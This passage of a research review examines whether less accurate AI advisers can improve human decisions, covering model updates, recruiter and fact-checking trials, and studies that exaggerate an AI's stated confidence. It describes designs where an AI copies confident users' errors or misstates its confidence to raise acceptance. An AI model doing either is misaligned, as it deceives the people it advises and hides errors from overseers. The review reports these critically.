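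Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while one who knew exactly which boxes to avoid would earn 3.2 cents per box. Halfway through, some players got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. A player who still knew where the errors were would then earn only 0.2 cents more per box. One who no longer knew, and accepted everything, would earn 1 cent per box.

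As expected, players did worse with an update that introduced new kinds of error than with no update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. They did better when the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed on, say, small blue squares instead of all blue squares. The benefit of the old version therefore came from players knowing its errors, not from its lower accuracy.

Ordinary retraining often makes what users have learned about a model out of date. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest figure was for a simple model that predicted deaths in hospital, whose new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version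 had got right.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposes adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss, with a weight the developer chooses. In the tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but near-perfect compatibility could require a significant loss. A developer might reasonably choose a slightly less accurate update, at least until users have had time to learn the errors of the better one.

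### Deciding what to automate and what to show

Both approaches depend on assumptions about how users respond to advice. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure how users respond and use that to design the system. Their method works for any yes-or-no question, and they tried it on fact-checking, where people judged whether statements were true.

The central quantity is V(*x*), the share of cases people get right after seeing that the AI puts the probability of "true" at *x*. The AI's assessments are calibrated, so an AI that decides alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should let the AI decide when V(*x*) is below this probability and let a person decide when it is above.

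The shape of V also determines what to show people. Suppose *x* is 0.5 in half of a batch of cases and 0.9 in the other half. The designer could show these numbers or hide the difference and show the average, 0.7, for every case. Hiding the difference helps only if V(0.7) is higher than the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9), which is impossible if V is convex, meaning that the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points.

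If V is convex and stays the same when the AI improves, people who see the AI's full assessment will never do worse on average with a better-informed AI. Better information moves the AI's assessments away from the middle and towards 0 and 1, which cannot lower the average of a convex curve.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but this drop was small enough that V stayed close to convex. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time. When its assessment was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed it.

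The researchers then tested five designs on 2,000 other people. GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% of statements.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's assessment | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No assessment of individual statements | 74.7% |
| People always | The AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three levels | 72.5% |
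| People always | No assessment of individual statements | 68.9% |

The predictions from the first experiment were all within about 1.6 points of these results, which is good evidence for the method. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on *x*, but one result suggests this is not quite true. People with no assessments did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them.

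Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. With web search, the model alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. If people saw its assessment and made every decision themselves, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 74.1% with GPT-4o. People would therefore do much better with the more accurate AI, but letting it decide alone would be more accurate still. The best design leaves 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and is less than half a percentage point more accurate than full automation.

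This calculation assumes that people would respond to a given *x* from the new model as they did to the same *x* from the old one. But years of good advice might make them less careful even when the AI reports low confidence. V would then fall as the AI improved, and an experiment lasting under an hour could not detect that decline.

### Whether hiding information counts as lowering accuracy

V may not be convex in other settings. With a study cost of 0.2, Dell'Acqua's recruiter stops checking once a candidate's chance of being good passes 80%, and accuracy immediately drops from 100% to the AI's own.

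Suppose half the candidates have a 60% chance of being good and half have a 90% chance. If she sees these numbers, she studies the first half, hires the rest without studying them, and is right 95% of the time. If she sees only the average of 75%, she studies everyone and is always right. Hiding information has improved her decisions but given her more work, and a less precise AI might have done the same.

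In this case, the AI recommends hiring from both groups and is right 75% of the time, with or without the detail. Now suppose the chance that hiring is the right decision is 20% in one group and 60% in the other. With the detail, the AI would recommend rejecting the first group and hiring the second, and would be right 70% of the time. With only the average of 40%, it would recommend rejecting everyone and would be right 60% of the time. Hiding information therefore makes the advice less accurate only when the missing detail would have changed a recommendation.

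Hiding information also has an advantage over using a weaker AI because the designer keeps the full assessment and can use it to decide which cases to automate or to check people's decisions afterwards. In the fact-checking experiment, though, hiding information had little benefit. Showing people three levels worked about as well as showing them exact numbers, and those who saw neither did worse if they had to decide every case.

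Agarwal and colleagues also considered distorting the assessments by reporting certainty whenever the AI was fairly confident. If people took these reports at face value, predicted accuracy would be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for honest reports. Once people learned what the reports meant, predicted accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

A designer can also withhold advice on particular cases. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) considers experts, such as radiologists, who make an initial decision before seeing the AI's. Advice can then improve a decision only by contradicting it, and contradictions take time to resolve. The adviser in the paper therefore gives a recommendation only when the expected benefit justifies that time. It adapts to each expert, using records of which cases they get wrong and when they accept advice. Wolczynski and colleagues note that a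 model with lower overall accuracy may be the better adviser if it is strong where the expert is weak. In their simulations, these tailored advisers added more value than the alternatives, but they need much more data about the expert than most organisations have.

### Agreeing with users where they are confident

An AI adviser that is accurate where people tend to make mistakes will not help them if they ignore its advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this problem. In the model, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. Otherwise, they accept the AI's advice with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. If it agrees with them on 90% of those cases, they accept its advice on the others 90% of the time.

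This creates a conflict for the developer. Training the AI on cases people find hard may make it disagree with them on the easy ones and so lose their trust. Training it to agree with them leaves less capacity for the hard cases. Amin and colleagues prove that, when the two aims conflict, no single model can be the best at both. They therefore train an "aligned" model to copy the user's answers on cases where the user is confident, and a "complementary" model to learn the correct answers on the rest. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident.

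The researchers tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. They collected judgements from real people on 500 images and used these judgements to simulate users, who were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

| AI | Solo accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
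| Complementary only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The single model trained for the team supports the claim that a less accurate AI can be better. Alone, it is 4.9 points less accurate than the standard model, but its users score 1.8 points higher than the standard model's users and slightly higher than the standard model alone. The two-model system doesn't support the claim because, although each of its models is less accurate than the standard model, together they are the most accurate adviser in the table. Its users would also have scored 7.5 points higher by accepting every answer.

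These results depend on the simulated users behaving as the model assumes, and on the choice to stop training early so that the AIs stayed near human level. The assumption that confident people never change their minds is especially important, because it means that the aligned model does no harm when it copies a confident user's mistake. The user would have ignored a correction. A real person might have listened, and someone who oversees an AI would want to hear about those mistakes.

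### Whether people can predict where current models fail

All these designs work better if people know when to doubt the AI. That was easy to learn with Marvin, whose errors followed a simple rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether current models' errors also follow simple rules. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of groups on average.

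A person's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which answers to check for these errors. Across types of question, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest tasks.

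Experience with similar questions is not a much better guide to when a model will fail. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. A user who had seen a model succeed on those three would have had good reason to trust it on the fourth.

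People could still learn some broad patterns. About 73% of wrong answers involved misperceiving an image, so it would be sensible to check answers about pictures more carefully than answers about text. The models are also weak where people are strong, so people should be able to correct many of these errors if they look for them. But a rule this broad means checking many correct answers to find a few wrong ones.

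Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, so their results may make errors look less predictable than they are in everyday use. They also did not ask people to predict the failures, which would have tested predictability directly.

Users also cannot rely on a model to express doubt when it is wrong. When Anthropic's models failed a question, they hedged or offered an alternative 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A person who accepted every unhedged answer, much as Bansal and colleagues' simulated user accepts confident advice, would therefore have accepted most of these wrong answers.

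## Experiments that vary how accurate the adviser is

A simulated user checks exactly as much as the designer assumes. Researchers can find out what real people do by randomly assigning them to advisers of different accuracy and comparing their final decisions. Dell'Acqua's trial with recruiters, which he ran to test his model, is the best-known of this kind and the main evidence that people can decide better with a less accurate adviser.

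### The recruiter trial

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each had an hour to review 44 applications for a software engineering job that required mathematical ability. For each application, they decided whether to call the candidate for an interview and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. They charged their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

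In most hiring studies, nobody knows which candidates were the best. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test. A decision was correct if the recruiter chose to interview someone who scored above a set threshold on the test, or rejected someone who scored below it.

He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI, and the other three saw recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The perfect AI reported the test result. The other two were real algorithms from an earlier experiment, in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the same maths scores. The 85% AI was the best of their algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two average ones. Recruiters knew from their instructions how accurate their AI was.

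The first 12 applications were for practice and did not affect pay. Recruiters judged four of them alone and eight with their AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the other 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions. He reports that including those recruiters gives consistent results.

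Each figure below is the average for the group with no AI plus the AI's estimated effect, adjusted for differences between recruiters. The confidence-weighted score runs from 1 (a wrong decision made with extreme confidence) to 10 (a right decision made with extreme confidence).

| Adviser | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
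|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% AI | 53.1% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% AI | 73.9% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect AI | 84.9% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made one more correct decision per hundred than those with the 85% AI. If the two AIs had equal effects, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time by chance (p = 0.52). The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from recruiters doing two percentage points better with the 85% AI to doing four points better with the 75% AI.

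The evidence is stronger for the confidence-weighted score, where the gap is 0.21 points and the p-value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for. But turning a wrong decision into a right one adds at most nine points to that decision's score, so one extra correct decision in a hundred explains at most 0.09 points of the gap. The rest must come from recruiters with the weaker AI being surer when they were right, less sure when they were wrong, or both. This could help a company that ranks candidates by the recruiter's confidence, but it does not mean the company would interview more of the right people.

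The clearest difference was in time. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, or 19 minutes of extra work for each additional correct decision. Recruiters with no AI took 20.2 seconds per application, so the 85% AI barely reduced the time spent, and the 75% AI increased it by half. Yet Dell'Acqua's model predicts that any informative AI will reduce effort when a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad. Perhaps the weaker AI contradicted recruiters more often, and they needed time to resolve the disagreement. Recruiters with the weaker AI clicked to open further details of the application only slightly more often, and this difference could be due to chance.

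Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage to experienced recruiters. Among the 113 who said they had considerable experience in recruitment, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. The other 49 did better with the 85% AI, which raised their accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the 75% AI. The pattern was similar for the 47 recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before. These groups are small, with only about a dozen less experienced recruiters per adviser, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that experience reverses the effect.

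He also reports that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI. The 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.3 points in the first 16 main applications and by 3.1 points in the last 16, so if they did learn this, they learned it in the practice rounds.

### What the two rates look like

Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but we can calculate both rates from the table. There are only two options, so a recruiter who disagrees with a wrong recommendation must be right. For each AI, only one pair of rates fits both the share of recommendations followed and the share of correct decisions.

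With the 85% accurate AI, recruiters were right in about 78% of the cases the AI got right and corrected about 52% of its errors. With the 75% accurate AI, they were right in 69% of the cases it got right and corrected 95% of its errors. The correction rate was almost halved with the more accurate AI, which appears to strongly confirm the theory.

The 95% is too high to be believable, though. These recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, and the instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls. It is hard to see how they could have spotted nearly all of those mistakes while rejecting almost a third of the AI's correct recommendations. If they had ignored the 75% AI completely, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time, assuming their errors were unrelated to the AI's, but they agreed with it only 53% of the time. The AI may have been less accurate on the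 last 32 applications than overall, but even if it was right on only 65% of them, the implied correction rate would still be 82%. The numbers may also be slightly inconsistent because they come from separate statistical adjustments. The direction of the change fits the theory, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

### Collins's objections

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that both groups did much worse than the 85% AI would have done alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI were barely more accurate than that AI alone, and recruiters with the 85% AI were more than ten points less accurate than theirs. He thinks the recruiters deferred to the AI too little, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

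The results from the group with the perfect AI strongly support him. These recruiters were told it was more than 99% accurate and saw it get every practice application right, yet they still overrode it 15% of the time, and were wrong each time they did. A trial famous for showing overreliance also shows a great deal of underreliance, which hurt the performance of the recruiters with the two best AIs more than any lack of vigilance did.

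Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Participants read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. The company was "very pleased" with the candidates the 85% AI chose and "pleased" with those the 75% AI chose. Any of these phrases could have changed how hard people worked. Collins doubts that the accuracy figures had any effect, and suggests describing the better AI in the words used for the weaker one to see whether the problem disappears.

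An earlier series of experiments gives his suspicion some support. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, which were right 80% of the time. But some people read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy.

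At first, people followed the model more often if they were told it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they were told 60% or 70% or given no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned how accurate they and the model had been. The stated figure then mattered much less, and people who had been told 70% no longer followed the model significantly less often than those who had been told 90% or 95%. In a second experiment, people learned halfway through that the model had been right only 55% of the time. After that, whether they had been told 60% or 90% made no detectable difference to how often they followed it.

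The rest of the description probably mattered in Dell'Acqua's experiment, since recruiters followed the 85% AI much more often than the 75% AI. The recruiters also had feedback before the main phase, so a ten-point difference in stated accuracy may have had little effect by then. Eight practice applications were too few to show them much about the AI, because the 85% AI would make 1.2 mistakes in eight on average and the 75% AI would make two.

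Dell'Acqua answers some of these objections in his paper. Collins understood that the preregistration, the plan filed before the experiment, had emphasised the confidence-weighted score. Dell'Acqua says the plan included both accuracy measures, but it was under embargo, so readers could not check. He agrees that a perfect AI should decide alone, but argues that firms want a person involved when the AI is imperfect, because applicants can game an algorithm and recruiters may know things it does not. Recruiters in the experiment had no such advantage, because they only judged maths ability from the application.

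He also estimates that following the AI more often reduced the confidence-weighted score. But the estimate compares the group with the 85% AI to the group with the 75% AI, so it cannot separate the effect of following advice more often from other effects of having a different AI. It does not show that people with the 85% AI would have done better by following it less.

Retellings have overstated the result. Recruiters with high-quality AI decided slightly better than those with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins, states that they decided worse. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and still cites the study as a 2022 working paper. There appears to be no journal version or replication. Collins expects the difference in time to replicate but not the difference in accuracy, a reasonable reading of the p-values.

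### Trials where the better adviser helped more

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), people tried to detect lies with advisers that differed far more in accuracy. They read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and had to work out which one was telling the truth. After guessing for all five transcripts, they saw an AI's guesses and could change their own. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some of the people knew the AI's accuracy.

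The 60%-accurate AI significantly improved people's final answers whether or not they knew its accuracy. The 40% AI did not help. The 20% AI's low accuracy did not make people vigilant unless they were told about it. People who weren't told did significantly worse than they had alone, because they expected the AI to be much better than it was. People who were told relied on it less and avoided the loss.

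This is good evidence that very bad advice does harm, but a weak test of Dell'Acqua's theory. People had already read the transcripts and made up their minds before they saw the AI's guesses, so a good AI had little chance to make them read less carefully. The three advisers were also all GPT-4, judging different transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues created the 20%-accurate AI by choosing four transcripts that GPT-4 had got wrong and one it had got right. People on their own also did worse than chance on these transcripts, so part of the difference between the groups comes from harder material.

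*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which develops rules for deciding when to involve a person, also varied the accuracy of advice in a supplementary test. When the advice was right about 60% of the time, the rules made substantial use of people and did better than the AI alone, provided that people's time cost nothing. People can contribute more when the AI is weak, but that does not mean they do better with a weak AI than with a strong one.

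In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) varied how sophisticated the adviser was. In 2016, the inspections department of a large American city gave its restaurant inspectors lists that combined their own priorities with restaurants selected by two algorithms. The simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The sophisticated one applied machine learning to past violations and data from the review site Yelp.

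Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly had 6.8 violations on average, weighted by seriousness. Those chosen by either algorithm had about five more. The two algorithms' choices differed by only 0.15, but the sample was small, so the true difference could be as large as four in either direction.

The public missed out on most of this improvement because inspectors preferred their own choices. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, but 27% of those that only the sophisticated algorithm had ranked highly and 29% of those that only the simple one had. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that inspectors had good reasons for this, such as shorter journeys or more overdue inspections. The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), also concludes that inspectors' other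 objectives explain only part of why they overrode the algorithms, and that doing so did not improve outcomes.

The inspectors rejected most of the advice. This does not fit Dell'Acqua's suggestion that the sophisticated algorithm may have brought no benefit because inspectors relied on its advice without paying enough attention. The sophisticated algorithm also did not predict detectably better than the simple one, so there was no clear gain in accuracy for inattention to cancel out.

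### Whether a weaker AI makes people more careful

A weaker adviser can help only if people notice that it is weaker and respond by checking its work more. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured part of this response in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using an AI that drew diagrams from written descriptions. They showed each of 577 people ten of the AI's attempts, of which one, three or five contained errors. Each person then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

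People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. For someone who expected the AI to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, its value would have fallen from 45 cents to 25 cents, but bids fell by less than a third as much. People had to write the descriptions themselves, so their bids also reflected how well they thought they could do so. Still, a large drop in accuracy only slightly reduced their willingness to use the AI. Whether the errors were in simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference, though an error in a simple diagram might seem more alarming.

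The experiment did not measure whether people who had seen more errors became better at spotting new ones. Unlike using an AI less, checking it better raises the correction rate without sacrificing good advice.

Other recent work suggests that people can follow an AI's mistakes even where the AI is unreliable. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Those who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The suggestions greatly improved people's answers to questions the model got right and made no meaningful difference to the rest. The study did not assign people to models of different accuracy, so it cannot show whether a better model would have made them check less.

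AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients. An AI's predictions strongly influenced their assessments, improving some and making others much worse.

An AI that performs poorly on its own can still make people less likely to find errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied attempts to reproduce the results of published research. Working without people, the AI reproduced only 37% of them. People with AI assistance did about as well as people without it on most measures, but they detected fewer major errors. This suggests that low accuracy does not reliably keep people alert.

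### Finding errors once they are rare

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer and so harder to find, even for people who are looking for them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises two long lines of research on this. In the first, people watching for a signal are more likely to miss it the rarer it is and the longer they have been watching. In the second, people supervising reliable automation check it less as its failures become less frequent.

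In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 57 students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. They worked in blocks of 80 images and knew before each block what share was cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

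The researchers also combined seven judgements at a time by majority vote. This reduced errors in most conditions, but in the 10% condition it increased the number of missed cancers, because the average student already missed more than half of them. If each of three people has a 49% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least two of them will spot it is about 48.5%, and the chance of a majority spotting it falls further with more people.

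Epping and colleagues attribute the misses to cognitive bias, but someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible would also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In the standard model of detection, evidence from the two kinds of cell follows overlapping bell curves, and the observer chooses how much evidence to require before calling a cell cancerous. When half the cells are cancerous, an ideal observer who is right 84% of the time misses 16% of the cancerous ones. If only 10% are cancerous, the same observer should require much stronger evidence. The observer then misses 54% of the cancerous cells, but false alarms fall from 16% to 2%, and overall accuracy rises to 93%.

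The same logic applies to checking an AI that is right 90% of the time. A checker who maximises joint accuracy should hesitate to overrule it and will let many of its errors through. Paying the checker for accuracy, as Dell'Acqua did, would not fix this. If a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, the checker's reward has to reflect that difference.

A person's sense of how common errors are can also change while the real cases stay the same. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images, and kept the share of cancerous cells among the real cases at 20%. They mixed in images with known answers and used these to give labellers feedback and determine their rewards. When half of these images were cancerous, labellers missed fewer cancers among the real cases than when 20% were. They also missed fewer if they could give a probability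 instead of a yes or no.

The labellers became more willing to report a rare problem after seeing more examples of it, which is encouraging for the planted errors that Yin, Su and Li propose in their economic model. But the labellers were looking at cells, not checking recommendations, so the experiment does not show that they would overrule an AI more readily.

People may also search less thoroughly when they think someone else has already looked. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes an experiment by Dietlind Cymek in which people inspected products for defects. Those who worked with a robot found 3.2 defects on average, 20% fewer than those who worked without one. The experiment did not compare robots of different accuracy, so simply sharing the job may have caused the drop.

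### Testing people on the same errors

None of these trials gave people advisers of different accuracy and then tested everyone on the same mistakes. In the recruiter trial, the two imperfect AIs made different mistakes, so recruiters may have corrected a smaller share of the better AI's errors only because those errors were harder to spot.

The third experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach shows how to avoid this. In the first half, each of 1,042 people saw a model that was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions on the same cases. People followed these predictions more often if the model had been more accurate in the first half, so their earlier experience must have caused the difference. The researchers measured how often people followed the model, but the same design could measure how many of the model's second-half errors people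 correct, since everyone sees the same ones. Varying the description of the model separately from its accuracy would also settle Collins's question about the wording.

Such a trial would need roughly 770 recruiters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in joint accuracy with Dell'Acqua's design, which had about 40 per group after exclusions. It should also last much longer than an hour. In the first 16 of the main applications, recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer on each than recruiters with no AI, but in the last 16 they spent only 7.8 seconds longer.

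## Experiments that vary how the advice is given

Researchers can hold an AI's accuracy fixed by giving everyone the same answers, and vary only what comes with those answers, such as the AI's stated confidence or its reasons. Any difference in people's decisions must then come from how the advice was presented.

### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues used four tasks that need no training. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and which of two income groups a person in census data belonged to. Each task had 32 questions. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then move their own marker. The "AI" answer was really the average answer of people who had done the task earlier without help.

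The researchers first showed 246 people the advice with its original confidence, and people changed their responses about half the time. The researchers used these data to train a model of when people move their marker and how far. They then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead the modelled people to the best final answers. The search could change the AI's confidence, but not which option it favoured:

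shown confidence = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(α · *L* + β))

Here *L* is the log-odds of the original confidence, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence stays the same. Raising β to about 0.54 turns 70% into 80%, and at β = 1 every answer is shown with at least 73% confidence. The search selected a large β, so even answers that were nearly guesses appeared with fairly high confidence.

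In the main test, 50 Americans per task saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, depending on the task. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with 50 British people each, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the painting task and 1.7 on the city task. Each version of a task had only about 25 people, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the combined American and British gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

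Exaggerating the adviser's confidence helped because the adviser was better than the people it advised, and they gave its advice too little weight. The table shows how they did before the exaggeration.

| Task | People alone | People with original advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

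On every task, people would have done better by accepting all the advice. According to Stanford HAI, they tended to ignore the AI when it was 60% to 70% confident and to respond when it was 80% to 90% confident. Exaggerating the AI's confidence moved more of its advice into the range where people listened. This helped most with paintings and cities, where the AI outperformed people by the most.

A smaller test with 100 people suggests that they benefited from following the AI more, not from knowing better when to follow it. One version showed the same near-certainty for every painting, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers were doubtful. Accuracy still rose by 11.2 points after people saw the advice, compared with 10.2 points with the original confidence and 12.8 with the exaggerated version. The groups are too small to rank the three versions, but the information in the original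 confidence evidently helped little.

Two features of the experiment may have favoured exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was more accurate than that for the paintings and cities. The advice's original confidence also differed from its actual accuracy by about seven points on average. Averages of many people's answers tend to be too cautious, so exaggerating the confidence may partly have corrected it.

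### When exaggeration backfires

Persuading people to follow more advice helps only if the additional advice they follow is mostly right. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, and exaggeration makes the person switch on 20 more of them, chosen at random:

AI right on 70 of the 100: 14 errors repaired, 6 correct answers lost, net gain of 8

AI right on 40 of the 100: 8 errors repaired, 12 correct answers lost, net loss of 4

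Exaggeration can also do harm when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, if they were already good at choosing which advice to reject. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which of three American cities a photograph showed. People alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 70%. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

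Advice with honest confidence raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, to roughly 77%, well above the AI's own score. Advice with exaggerated confidence raised it by only 7.2 points, and advice with understated confidence by 6.5. When confidence was exaggerated, people accepted more advice, but more of it was wrong. Accepting more advice at random should have helped slightly, because the AI was right more often than they were. The people who saw honest confidence must therefore have been choosing fairly well which advice to accept, and exaggeration led others to choose worse.

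These results are compatible with those of Vodrahalli and colleagues. Their AI outperformed people by 26 points on paintings and 17 on cities, so almost any increase in acceptance of its advice would have helped. Here the AI outperformed people by only five points.

Exaggerating an AI's confidence also relies on that confidence being about right to begin with. This is often untrue of language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that they are generally overconfident whether their answers are right or wrong. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several ways of getting confidence estimates from such models and found that asking for a number gave the worst calibration. A developer who raised these numbers would add to an existing exaggeration.

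### What happens when people find out

One objection is that misstating confidence is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and say their method is not suitable for practical use. According to Stanford HAI, Zou defends the approach by arguing that people make the final decision and will sometimes err anyway, and that well-calibrated advice cannot prevent mistakes if people ignore it. This is a fair point about average accuracy, but it does not help a user who needs to know how far to trust a particular answer.

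A more practical objection is that exaggeration will stop working once people learn of it, though they may not learn of it quickly. In the city experiment, after ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 other people, telling them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving them feedback during practice. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74% now recognised the overconfidence. This group accepted 46% of the advice, compared with 70% in the first experiment, and trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for people who knew that their AI was well calibrated. Knowing about the overconfidence therefore led people to rely on the AI too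 little instead of too much. However, the warning may have made them too suspicious, because its example was an AI that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

People may adjust better if they can see for themselves how often the AI is right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were actually equally common, so people could only go by the AI's confidence and the feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. By then they judged the AI correctly 87% of the time, about the same as people with a well-calibrated AI.

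Learning was easy in this setting because feedback was immediate and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Many real decisions have neither advantage. But in all the experiments, informed users stopped giving exaggerated advice the extra weight its designer intended. Agarwal and colleagues likewise predict from their fact-checking calculations that exaggeration will help at first and become slightly worse than honesty once people understand it.

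An AI's exaggerated confidence might also affect how confident people are in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) discusses "confidence alignment", in which people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the AI's stated confidence. A person who becomes overconfident in this way may be less inclined to check the decision later.

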